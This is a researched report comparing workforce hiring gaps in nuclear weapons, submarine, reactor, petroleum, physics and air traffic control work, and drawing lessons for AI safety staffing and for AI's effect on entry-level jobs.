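None of the three parts went as planned. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then lost its funding to other warhead programmes. It got more money in 2004, but NNSA did less work there than intended. The agency dropped the substitute at the start, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again and partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests.

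In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue, which failed to meet the September deadline, and it went back to the substitute. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost came to $69 million:

| What NNSA paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
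| Developing the substitute | $23 million |
| Keeping the Pantex assembly plant on standby for a year | $24 million |

That was about 2% of the $3.1 billion NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

Engineers eventually traced the problem to an impurity that the original purification process had left in an ingredient. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. The modern process removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse, so the engineers added a measured amount back.

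The original team had never known about the role of the impurity, so neither better records of what they understood nor a retired engineer could have explained it. Continuous production might still have made the fault easier to find. If an experienced crew had changed only the purification and the next batches had failed, the likely cause would have been obvious. After the gap, NNSA had a new building, new staff and a changed ingredient, and any of these could have been the cause.

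### Was it lost knowledge or bad management?

NNSA denied that it had lost the knowledge. It said that it had faced the normal difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, that retirements had complicated the task, and that the new Fogbank was as good as the old, if not better. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the agency's answers.

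The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blamed management, arguing that GAO had found a badly run programme and no lack of technical expertise. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* took a similar view of the Los Alamos explanation, concluding that production had only needed some emphasis. Both groups had a political reason to care, because supporters of new warhead designs had used the loss of skilled staff as an argument for replacing old warheads instead of refurbishing them.

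The evidence for poor management is strong. GAO noted that the plant's late opening matched the warhead's delay almost exactly. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the plant's construction and couldn't settle a dispute about which safety rules applied. NNSA was refurbishing the B61 bomb at the same time and set an unrealistic schedule for that too. It tried and failed to make a substitute for one of the B61's materials, then recovered the original from decommissioned bombs.

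But some of the management failures may also have come from a gap in work. The Fogbank plant was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, and GAO thought the lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety rules made problems more likely. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff. NNSA's review of an earlier refurbishment, which ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, had already warned that it was often wrong to assume that "we did it before so we can do it again."

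The gap in work probably caused the technical problem, but how long that problem delayed the warhead depended on management. With two full years of practice in the new plant, NNSA might have found the impurity in time. The harm was also temporary, since NNSA began making usable Fogbank in spring 2008 and finished refurbishing the W76s in 2018.

### Writing the knowledge down

The weapons laboratories tried to record what their older staff knew. The Los Angeles Times (1995) described the Knowledge Preservation Project, an archive scientists started because they feared weapons skills were quickly disappearing. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory still film experienced people and store the videos for training. One team member said that much of the information "resides only in the heads of people" and that time to collect it was running out.

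Records can also survive without anyone using them. Between 1952 and 1989, Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado, made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads, and its staff documented the work thoroughly. After the plant shut, the records went into boxes in a vault, where people nearly forgot them, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Los Alamos took over the work and made cores for the stockpile again in 2007, as its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2007) reported. It made about 30 over the next few years, then stopped. In October 2024 it made the first core for a new generation of warheads. Good records evidently didn't make the restart quick, but the delay is weak evidence about the value of records, because the government also had to decide how many cores it wanted and pay for somewhere to make them.

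The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) gave similar advice about submarines. Design, construction and management skills decline unless somebody deliberately maintains them, and engineers need to know the circumstances behind an old lesson to judge whether it still applies. A bare procedure tends to leave those circumstances out. The Fogbank records are an extreme case, since even the people who wrote them didn't know which circumstances mattered.

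### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain designed its Vanguard submarines, which carry nuclear missiles, in the 1980s. It put its last attack submarine before Astute into service in 1991. Employment at the shipyard in Barrow, which builds the country's nuclear submarines, fell from over 14,000 in 1990 to under 6,000 in 1995. The Ministry of Defence ordered the first three Astute submarines in 1997 and expected the first in service in 2005, but the Navy did not commission it until August 2010. By late 2009, the three submarines were 57 months late and £1.35 billion, or 53%, over their original budget.

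RAND, a research organisation that often works for governments, studied five American, British and Australian submarine programmes in *Learning from Experience*. In the volume on Astute, Schank, Lacroix and colleagues conclude that both the MOD and the company greatly underestimated the effect of the long gap since the previous nuclear submarines.

They also underestimated the effect of the MOD's decision to hand over to industry much of the responsibility it used to carry itself. A shipyard that had lost many of its experienced staff had to take on unfamiliar duties, while the MOD had fewer experts who could notice that the yard was struggling.

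The design also caused delays. The MOD had hoped for a modest development of its existing attack submarines, but Astute used the larger reactor from the Vanguard class and needed a bigger hull. The Barrow shipyard also adopted 3D design software that it had never used for a whole submarine. Even an experienced team would probably have needed more time than the contract allowed. The final overrun doesn't show how much each cause added to the delay.

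Recovery began in 2003, when the MOD and the builder, by then part of BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract. The MOD put in about £430 million more and BAE £250 million. They also brought in the American submarine builder Electric Boat, whose engineers helped with the design software and the detailed drawings. Some of them worked at Barrow. Britain could borrow experienced people because the United States had designed two classes of attack submarine since the 1980s. These engineers filled the same role as the mid-career outside hires who would close the gap in the cohort model, but they had much more relevant experience than most outsiders would.

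Barrow's workforce has since grown to more than 10,000, but its submarines haven't become quicker to build. The first Astute took about nine and a half years from the start of assembly to commissioning, and the sixth, commissioned in 2025, took about twelve. The longer build doesn't mean that Barrow failed to relearn the work, because the MOD deliberately slowed some of the later submarines to keep the yard busy until it could start on the next class. In effect, the MOD accepted later deliveries and higher costs to avoid another gap.

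### Keeping a team or rebuilding one

Whether it is worth paying people through a gap depends on what the gap would otherwise cost. If a core team prevents the whole loss, the largest team worth keeping has

N = pR / (cY)

people. Here R is the extra cost the gap would cause, p is the chance that the employer will need the skill again, c is the annual cost of one person, and Y is the length of the gap in years. The formula ignores interest, which would make the team slightly smaller.

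For Fogbank, R is about $45 million if it includes the production problems and the substitute. Production stopped 18 years before the bad batches of 2007. At $250,000 a year per specialist, the government could have justified keeping a team of ten for those 18 years if it was certain to need Fogbank again, or a team of five if the chance was 50%. The Department of Energy ended production before anyone had planned the W76 refurbishment, so letting the team go may have been reasonable. Keeping good records and the pilot plant would have been a cheaper precaution.

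The same calculation supports a much larger team for Astute, because a core team is worth more when a very expensive project will later depend on it. If the gap lasted ten years and caused only a fifth of the £1.35 billion overrun, or £270 million, the MOD could have justified paying 270 designers throughout at £100,000 a year each. That fifth is a guess, but even a tenth would have paid for 135 people.

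Standby teams are expensive, however. NNSA spent $24 million to keep Pantex ready for a single year, more than it spent on solving the Fogbank production problems. Part of that money went to maintaining technicians' skills. Employees also need real work to stay skilled, since a designer who spends ten years on the payroll without designing anything may not be much better prepared than a new one.

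For that reason, RAND suggested in 2007 that the US Navy do more than pay designers to wait. The Navy could either start the next submarine class early and spread the design over more years, or employ more designers than the current work required. From 2008, American designers also worked with Britain on a missile compartment that both countries' next submarines would use.

The Americans avoided a gap like Britain's by keeping their submarine designers employed, but this didn't preserve the suppliers and tradespeople the designers depend on. In 2024 the Navy expected the first of its new Columbia submarines to be 12 to 16 months late. Some large components had arrived late, and shipyards were short of skilled workers.

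A cheaper option is to keep a reserve of former employees. The Chiles Commission wanted the weapons programme to keep a small list of those with important skills who could return if needed, and to use more retirees as trainers and reviewers. This costs little while people are healthy and willing, but it only delays the loss of a generation and doesn't replace it. Retirees can train successors only if the laboratories also hire new staff.

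### Reactors and the return of students

In the United States, students came back to nuclear engineering well before the industry could build reactors again. Universities awarded fewer than 200 bachelor's degrees in the subject each year in the early 2000s and more than 400 in 2008, but construction of a new generation of reactors didn't start until 2013. Universities can double the number of graduates in a few years if students expect jobs, but the number of people who had managed the construction of a reactor couldn't grow until construction resumed.

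France had the same difficulty at Flamanville 3, a reactor in Normandy. EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, began building it in 2007, sixteen years after work last began on a French reactor. EDF expected to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 2012, but by 2019 the estimate was €12.4 billion. Jean-Martin Folz, who investigated the failure that year for EDF and the French government, identified a general loss of skills in the industry as one of the causes.

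Folz found many other causes. The first estimates were unrealistic, EDF started building before it had finished enough of the design, it organised the project badly, and nuclear regulations had changed. Some of the worst problems were with welds on the main steam pipes, which EDF had to redo at a cost of about €1.5 billion. Inexperienced welders were partly to blame, but EDF had also chosen a stricter standard than usual for these pipes and failed to make sure that its contractors followed it.

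The same type of reactor, the EPR, went up in Finland and China too, which helps to separate the gap from the design.

| Reactor | Recent construction in that country | Construction began | First power to the grid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | None for 30 years | 2005 | 2022 | About 17 years |
| Flamanville 3, France | None for 16 years | 2007 | 2024 | About 17 years |
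| Taishan 1, China | Many reactors under construction | 2009 | 2018 | About 9 years |
| Taishan 2, China | Many reactors under construction | 2010 | 2019 | About 9 years |

EDF planned to build Flamanville in four and a half years. The Chinese reactors took about twice that, even though China's nuclear industry was building constantly, so much of the delay probably came from a difficult design and an unrealistic plan. Flamanville took eight years longer than the Chinese reactors. Lost skills are a plausible cause of some of that extra time, but the Chinese builders also started later, could learn from the European mistakes, and worked under a different regulator. Four reactors are too few to tell how much each of these factors contributed.

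France's nuclear industry is now trying to hire on a large scale. In 2023 it employed about 220,000 people and estimated that it would need around 100,000 recruits over ten years, including replacements for retirees. It will have to train many of the recruits while its experienced staff are also building new reactors.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

All these fields ran short of orders. Warhead designers had no new warheads to design, and French engineers had no reactors to build, so even those who stayed lost practice. AI safety has more research to do than its staff can manage, so experienced researchers who stay in the field keep in practice, although junior researchers lack supervisors. AI safety's staff has also grown quickly since 2022, whereas the weapons sites lost people through most of the 1990s.

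People who leave AI safety organisations may also be easier to consult later. Someone who retired from Y-12 in the early 1990s might have been dead or too ill to help by the time NNSA wanted Fogbank again. AI safety researchers are mostly young, and many who leave an organisation take a job at another one nearby, so they could come back or at least answer questions for decades. The knowledge is also less concentrated, because researchers publish many of their methods and share code, while the weapons laboratories had to keep theirs secret and could recruit only American citizens.

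Nuclear and submarine engineers also get fewer chances to learn than AI safety researchers. A submarine designer may work on only two or three new classes in a career, and a reactor takes years to build even without delays. Many AI safety experiments take days or weeks, so someone who joins after a hiring halt could learn from many mistakes in three years. AI safety knowledge also goes out of date sooner. The original Fogbank process was still worth recovering after two decades, but a technique for studying the language models of 2020 may be little use on today's, so losing its inventor matters less.

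AI safety still shares some of these risks. A small AI safety organisation can depend on one person's unwritten reasons for choosing its problems, as ARC did on Paul Christiano when Winer first visited. Researchers also can't fully test whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems, just as warhead designers can't check their judgment with a nuclear explosion. Short experiments help people learn to run experiments, but they give less feedback on whether a line of research was worth pursuing. If a hiring halt weakened researchers' judgment about which research is worth pursuing, the field might not find out for years.

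Outside help would also be harder to find. Britain could get help from Electric Boat because American shipyards had kept working through the British gap. Most AI safety organisations recruit from the same small group of experienced people and depend on a few funders or on AI companies, so a general halt would affect nearly all of them at once. They would have to recruit replacements from other fields, who would still need time to learn which safety questions matter.

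## Petroleum engineering, air traffic control and physics after hiring halts

Nuclear and submarine engineers went years without new work, but American oil fields, airports and physics departments kept operating through their hiring halts. They therefore show more clearly how long a field takes to replace people it didn't train. Petroleum engineering attracted few students for about twenty years after the 1980s. Air traffic control still hasn't made up for training it missed in 2013. Physics had the opposite problem, because universities kept training more people after the jobs began to disappear.

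### Petroleum engineering and the "great crew change"

Oil prices slipped in the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. Oil companies laid off staff and hired few graduates. Petroleum engineering programmes in the United States had 11,014 students in 1983, according to Texas Tech University data in Oil & Gas 360. Enrolment was already falling when the price collapsed, and the subject stayed unpopular for about two decades.

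The halt left oil companies with many engineers who had joined by the early 1980s and few who were ten or twenty years younger. By the 2000s the industry was calling the expected retirement of the older group the "great crew change". When the American Petroleum Institute asked companies in which fields they might be short of experts by 2009, they named petroleum engineering most often.

Hart Energy suggested that fear of a shortage was increasing demand for staff. It pointed out that the average petroleum engineer was 41, which left about 14 years to train a successor even if people retired early. But an average can hide a missing cohort. If half of a company's engineers are 27 and half are 55, their average age is also 41, yet the company has nobody in mid-career.

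The predicted crisis only partly happened. Oil companies struggled with skill shortages for much of the decade before 2015, but they managed the shale boom, one of the fastest expansions in the industry's history. Engineers who graduated in the early 1980s worked through most of the boom. Someone who graduated at 22 in 1983 was 54 in 2015, when many of that generation were retiring. Companies had also spent about a decade recruiting more graduates to replace them, as JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Schools Begin To See Enrollment Declines* describes. Then oil prices fell again in 2014, and employers needed fewer people. It is unclear how much each of these factors helped, or how much work companies gave to contractors and engineers from other fields.

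Most of the data on student numbers comes from Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech, who has surveyed university departments every year since 1992. His figures appear in JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Undergraduate enrolment reached 11,474 in autumn 2014, as oil prices were falling, and was down to 6,263 three years later. But students who had enrolled during the boom kept graduating. American universities awarded a record 2,550 bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering in 2017, according to JPT, compared with 1,529 at the previous peak in 1983. These graduates entered the job market three years after prices fell.

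Since then, the subject has shrunk again. JPT reported that 660 students were due to graduate in 2024, about a quarter of the 2017 figure, while oil companies competed to hire them. Executives seemed untroubled, according to JPT's *US Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates Keep Falling*. One reason may be that, according to JPT, the industry relies on graduates of the last boom during long slumps. The class of 2017 now has about nine years' experience, so companies should have plenty of mid-career engineers. If today's small classes cause a shortage at that level, it will probably appear in the 2030s.

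Undergraduates have begun to return to petroleum engineering. Hart Energy reports that first-year enrollment at 22 schools around the world rose from 535 in 2022 to 745 in 2024. But JPT's *Petroleum Engineering Research Shifts Focus From Oil and Gas to New Horizons* reports that the number of researchers training in oil and gas topics is dropping sharply. If the decline continues, universities could have enough students in the 2030s but too few people to teach them.

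### Why supply overshoots

In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman used the cobweb model to explain such swings among engineers. In the model, students choose a subject based on current salaries but graduate several years later, when the market may have changed. High salaries attract too many students, their graduation pushes salaries down, and the next intake is too small.

Kuehn and Salzman explain why engineering is prone to this. The degree is long and has a fixed curriculum, so supply lags behind demand. Employers can't easily use people with other skills in the meantime, so they bid up salaries.

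Suppose that 1,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $100,000. Oil prices then rise for good, and employers would pay the same 1,000 graduates $130,000 each. Every 100 extra graduates lower the starting salary by $5,000, and every extra $10,000 in salary attracts 100 more students, who graduate four years later. If G is the number of graduates and S is the starting salary, then

S = 130,000 − 50 × (G − 1,000)

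G four years later = 1,000 + (S − 100,000) / 100

| Years after oil prices rise | Graduates per year | Starting salary |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1,000 | $130,000 |
| 4–7 | 1,300 | $115,000 |
| 8–11 | 1,150 | $122,500 |
| 12–15 | 1,225 | $118,750 |

The market needs 1,200 graduates a year at a salary of $120,000. It first gets 100 too many, then 50 too few, then 25 too many, and so on. If students responded twice as strongly to salaries, the number of graduates would keep switching between 1,000 and 1,600 every four years. If they responded even more strongly, the swings would grow.

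Students who understood the market would see that $130,000 couldn't last, and 1,200 of them would enrol straight away. In *The Engineering Labor Market*, Ryoo and Rosen (2004) tested whether real engineering students behave more like this. Students in their model consider the value of a whole career, including the years of study, instead of the salary on the day they enrol. According to the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, Ryoo and Rosen compared expectations based on current wages, past wages, future wages, or a mixture of past and future. They concluded that students look ahead, which makes supply less volatile than the cobweb model implies, though enrolment was still very sensitive to career prospects.

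Petroleum engineering offers some support for both views. The record class of 2017 looks like the result of a cobweb cycle, but it doesn't prove that students were short-sighted, since a student who enrolled in 2013 could have thought carefully about the future and still not foreseen the price fall. Enrolment later kept falling when oil prices recovered, which broke the usual link between the two. This decline is harder to explain by salaries at the time, because students who looked only at the good jobs on offer would have enrolled. EnergyCapital, citing the Wall Street Journal, says students worried about job security as the world moves away from oil.

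Like foresight, a faster supply of workers dampens the swings. An appendix in another report by the National Academies notes that the United States began admitting more skilled workers on temporary visas in 1990. Employers could then hire engineers from abroad within about a year instead of waiting for students to graduate, which makes the cycles shorter and the changes in wages smaller. Experienced entrants could have the same effect in AI safety.

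Ryoo and Rosen's result for engineers may not apply as well to people with doctorates. Doctoral students take longer to enter the job market, so they have to forecast further ahead. Employers can also sometimes hire someone with a lesser degree instead.

### Physics after 1970

Before the Second World War, the number of American physics doctorates grew more slowly than the number in many other subjects. At the 1930s rate, it would have taken 18 years to double. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). The number of universities awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

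Kaiser, a historian of physics, doubts that the cobweb model explains this. He writes that the model has worked in many labour markets, but that decades of effort have not produced a version that accurately predicts the supply of scientists and engineers. He compares the growth of physics to a speculative bubble, in which enthusiasm attracts attention, attention attracts money, and the money seems to justify the enthusiasm.

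His best example is a statistic from the 1950s that the Soviet Union produced two to three times as many graduates a year as the United States in a broad group of technical subjects. It came from Nicholas DeWitt, one of the researchers at Harvard and MIT who studied how many scientists and engineers the Soviet Union was training. DeWitt warned at length that the degrees weren't comparable and that many of the Soviet students had studied by post, but newspapers, officials and eminent physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. The ratio also held only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. In physics, DeWitt's tables showed the United States ahead by two to one.

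The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. American politicians and their scientific advisers used the launch and the supposed gap in training to argue for the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed the following year. The act funded about 1,750 new graduate fellowships annually when the United States was awarding only 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

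A few years later, funding and political support began to decline. The Defense Department, which had funded nearly all physics graduate students since the war, began to question what it gained from basic research at universities. The government stopped exempting graduate students from military service, and in the early 1970s it cut spending on defence and education. At the American Institute of Physics' placement service, employers had outnumbered job-seekers until the mid-1960s. By 1968 there were nearly four physicists for each advertised job, and in 1971 there were 1,053 for 53 jobs. Some of these physicists must have found work elsewhere, but a student who began a doctorate in 1965, when employers were competing for physicists, could have finished in 1971, when there were about 20 physicists for each job.

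Physics training was slow to adjust. New physics doctorates peaked in 1971, three years after the surplus had become obvious, and had fallen by 47% by 1980, compared with 8% across all subjects. The boom may also have made jobs scarce for longer by filling posts with young people, since a professor who got a permanent job at 30 in 1965 could keep it until 2000.

A 1964 report predicted that a shortage of graduates would cause a crisis in American physics by 1970. The crisis came by then, but the shortage was of jobs, according to Optica's *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. The economist Allan Cartter came closer in 1965, when he predicted that by 1968 universities would have more new PhDs available than they needed for faculty growth, as Gruner (1970) recalled. His warning evidently did little to slow the training of physicists. In *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970*, Koch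 was still asking why the crisis had come so abruptly.

The number of new physics doctorates took about twenty years to return almost to its old peak, and then it fell again. From 1986, the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned that the country would be short of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, based on a study that estimated only supply, not demand. Funding and enrolment grew until the Cold War ended. Unemployment among mathematicians and scientists with doctorates then rose above 10%, and by 2002 the number of new physics doctorates was 26% below its 1990s peak. Congress held hearings, and the NSF closed the division that had made the forecast.

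A Physics World review of a book by Michael Teitelbaum calls the pattern "alarm/boom/bust" and says the first cycle did American physicists the most harm. A new warning of a shortage may still be correct, but the repeated alarms suggest checking what was counted and whether anyone has estimated how many jobs there will be.

### Air traffic control after 1981

Air traffic control has had the opposite problem, with too few new people reaching the job. In August 1981, President Reagan dismissed most US controllers for going on strike. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired many replacements over the next few years.

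Controllers who joined in the early 1980s were bound to leave at about the same time, because controllers can retire with a full pension after 25 years' service and usually have to stop at 56. Their retirements peaked in 2007, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, and the agency had to hire heavily again (years here are the government's fiscal years, which end in September). Rapid hiring after one shortage had led to a wave of retirements a generation later. Another wave could follow in the early 2030s, since people who joined in 2008 will reach 25 years' service in 2033.

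The next interruptions were much shorter. In March 2013, automatic cuts in government spending led the FAA to freeze hiring. It hired 554 trainees that year instead of the planned 1,234, and about 1,200 fewer than planned over three years, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025). A 35-day government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 stopped all hiring and training. In 2020 the pandemic closed the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City for four months, and many control towers and radar centres stopped or slowed the training of new staff. The FAA hired about 500 people in 2021, down from its original plan of 910.

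Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired about two thirds of the controllers it needed under its own staffing model, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). Shutdowns and the pandemic were outside the FAA's control, but until 2023 its annual plans also didn't include making up the losses. By GAO's count, the workforce in 2025 was about 6% smaller than ten years earlier, although the number of flights had grown by about 10%. Overtime rose from 1.7% of working time in 2013 to 7.3% in 2025, but not all of that was due to a shortage, because well-staffed centres also used a lot of overtime.

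### Why the FAA can't catch up quickly

A typical FAA job advert for people without experience brings in about 18,500 applications, but officials told GAO that the agency still needs more qualified applicants. The bigger limit, according to the FAA, is its capacity to train new hires to become certified controllers, who can work every position at their facility without supervision. Trainees spend several months at the Academy, then practise on live traffic beside an experienced controller. At the centres that handle high-altitude flights, certification takes an average of at least 4.8 years from the first job offer. At the largest airports it takes about 5.5 years, because most people have to qualify at a smaller facility first.

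A shortage of instructors has been the main limit on how fast the FAA can train controllers. The National Academies found that too few former controllers were willing to teach. The FAA believed it had solved this problem at its own academy, but control facilities in expensive cities still found it hard to recruit trainers. Training success rates had also fallen, as FLYING's *Report Shows Continuing Lag in ATC Hiring* notes, so producing each new controller took more instruction than before.

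The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028. AIN (2026) reported in May that the agency had already made 60% of that year's planned hires. It expects to lose 5,307 people over the same three years:

| Reason for leaving | Expected losses, 2026–2028 |
|---|---|
| Leaving or failing at the Academy | 2,288 |
| Leaving or failing during training at a facility | 635 |
| Retirement | 717 |
| Resignation, dismissal or death | 501 |
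| Promotion or transfer to other work | 1,166 |

Losses in training are four times as large as retirements and equal about 42% of the planned intake, so roughly 58 of every 100 recruits would become certified. This is approximate because some trainees who drop out in a given year joined earlier. The agency expects to lose 760 certified controllers in 2026. At that success rate, it would need about 1,300 recruits a year to replace that many. It hired fewer than that in six of the eleven years from 2013 to 2023, although it may have needed fewer then because more trainees succeeded.

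Even large hiring classes therefore add few controllers at first. In 2024 the FAA hired 1,811 people, but the number of controllers who were certified or requalifying after a move rose by only 108.

How long a full recovery takes also depends on how many controllers the country needs. NATCA (2025), the controllers' union, put the shortage at about 3,800 and rejected the National Academies' preferred method of calculating it. In 2026 the FAA reduced its target from 14,633 controllers to 12,563, partly because it now assumes each controller is available for more of the working day. The union told FLYING it had no part in the new plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*.

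The FAA expects to have 11,312 certified controllers in 2028. If 58% of each intake becomes certified after five years, losses stay at the level forecast for 2028, and the agency keeps hiring 2,400 people a year, it would reach its new target for certified controllers in about 2032, nearly two decades after the 2013 hiring freeze. It would reach the old target in about 2036. Trainees can do some of the work, so the system could have enough staff sooner.

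Experienced recruits could speed up staffing. Former military controllers can skip the Academy, but they and others with previous controller experience fell from 37% of recruits in 2019 to 20% in 2023. Fewer people were leaving military and Defense Department jobs, which the FAA can do little about. Controllers can also move from overstaffed facilities to understaffed ones, where they typically qualify in 18 months. About 218 a year leave overstaffed facilities, but only 45 of them go to the facilities with the worst shortages.

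In 2025, the FAA also paid nearly 400 controllers and supervisors an average of about $31,000 to postpone retirement. Some would have stayed anyway, since only about a quarter retire in the first year they are eligible. But those who stay because of the bonus are available immediately, while a new recruit needs about five years to be ready.

The agency could also use its existing controllers better. They spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift directing traffic, down from 4.7 in 2008, and local managers still draw up schedules by hand. The FAA calculates that five hours a shift would be enough to meet its new target. That estimate may be optimistic, but it is another reason not to measure a shortage by headcount alone.

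### Which field does AI safety resemble?

At entry level, AI safety looks more like physics around 1970. Fellowships train more people than the field has jobs for, and many people join after hearing that the field is short of talent. AI safety also depends on a few sources of money, as physics did. If a large funder or AI company withdrew, jobs could disappear while thousands of people were still applying for fellowships.

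An AI safety surplus might not last as long, because a fellowship takes months rather than the years needed for a doctorate. Programmes could reduce their intakes within a year of seeing that their graduates couldn't find work, but they would have to look for the problem. In physics, the ratio of applicants to jobs had already reversed by 1968, but the number of new doctorates kept rising until 1971.

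The physicists of 1971 had finished their doctorates, so a university that found the money for another post could have filled it with someone who already knew how to do research. Most AI safety fellows still need supervision, so more money for salaries wouldn't immediately turn them into mid-career researchers. AI safety is closer to air traffic control, which has thousands of applicants, a shortage of fully trained controllers, and too few experienced staff to teach newcomers.

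The comparison with air traffic control has limits. A trainee controller can't direct traffic alone until an instructor certifies them for that position, while a junior researcher can produce useful results much earlier. AI safety also has no certificate that employers can use to judge when someone is ready to work independently.

The FAA's experience also suggests that fear of losing trainees to rivals is not the only reason employers train too few people. The agency employs most of the country's civilian controllers, so it benefits from nearly all of the training it pays for, yet it hired too few for a decade. A shared fund for training AI safety researchers would reduce free-riding, but it could still train too few people if its budget stopped and started every year.

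Petroleum engineering was short of mid-career people in the 2000s, and today it has many of them but few graduates. AI safety is short of mid-career people but not of graduates, so a recruitment campaign like the one oil companies ran would mostly lengthen the queue for supervised jobs.

A funder could test how far each comparison holds by paying for more research posts and watching how employers fill them. If employers quickly hired recent fellows and supervised them well, the main limit would have been money, as it was in physics. If the posts stayed empty or the fellows got little supervision, the main limit would be training capacity, as it is at the FAA. The main limit probably differs between employers, since a few of the larger ones in MATS's interviews had spare capacity.

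## How AI affects entry-level jobs and learning across the economy

Oil companies, physics departments and the FAA mostly took on fewer juniors because money ran short. AI could lead even growing employers to do the same, because it can take over work they used to give to beginners. It could also leave the number of junior jobs unchanged but make people learn less in them. Either way, the profession would later be short of mid-career people, but the first problem requires hiring more juniors and the second requires training them better.

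The evidence on hiring covers millions of workers, but so much else changed at the same time that it's hard to isolate the effect of AI. The evidence on learning comes mostly from randomised experiments, which do isolate the effect but are small and short.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how easily a language model could do each job's tasks. Exposure is high for software developers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, and low for builders and cleaners.

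Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%, so there is no sign that AI is reducing employment overall.

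Since 2022, the gap has come from employers hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, while those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave. A hiring halt produces much the same pattern in the first years of the cohort model. Starting salaries for young people show no clear link with exposure.

Data on how people use AI strengthen the case that it is responsible for slower employment growth among young workers. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model, Claude, by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use these classifications to score occupations on automation, meaning how often users hand tasks over. In occupations scoring one standard deviation higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and nearly the same for those over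 40. Where people mostly used AI to help with a task, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. An ordinary economic slowdown wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

The fall in AI-exposed jobs for young people was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. This is weaker evidence, because those states may differ in other ways, such as in how many technology companies they have.

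### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists attributed the original Stanford result to this rise. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for that sensitivity, the gap hardly changes.

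The table compares young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of jobs, so its first row differs slightly from the 19% above.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap, firms followed since 2018 | Gap, firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Amount of remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
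| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The measure of interest-rate sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss office employers that had relied on cheap borrowing.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the fall. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, which had disappeared by November 2022. The other 17 came over the next three and a half years and are much harder to attribute to over-hiring. If the surplus recruits had stayed and left no openings for new ones, employment of people aged 26 to 30 should have grown faster in exposed jobs than elsewhere, but it didn't.

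Leaving out technology firms changes the result only slightly, and leaving out computer jobs changes it hardly at all. This is also evidence against explaining the result by a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

Remote work is a serious alternative explanation for the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job adverts, and find that the link between AI exposure and employment weakens considerably once they account for working from home. Employers may plausibly hire fewer juniors when staff work remotely because juniors learn less at home, which would make them a worse investment. Ide describes a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American company. It found that younger engineers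 got more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result using Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. They also repeated the method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a lower share of juniors among new hires. But they identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used a rating of each role's seniority, so a 35-year-old who has just changed career would count as a junior only by Lambert and Schindler's definition. Firms that went remote also seem to have been more likely to adopt AI later, so remote work and AI may have combined effects that neither study can separate.

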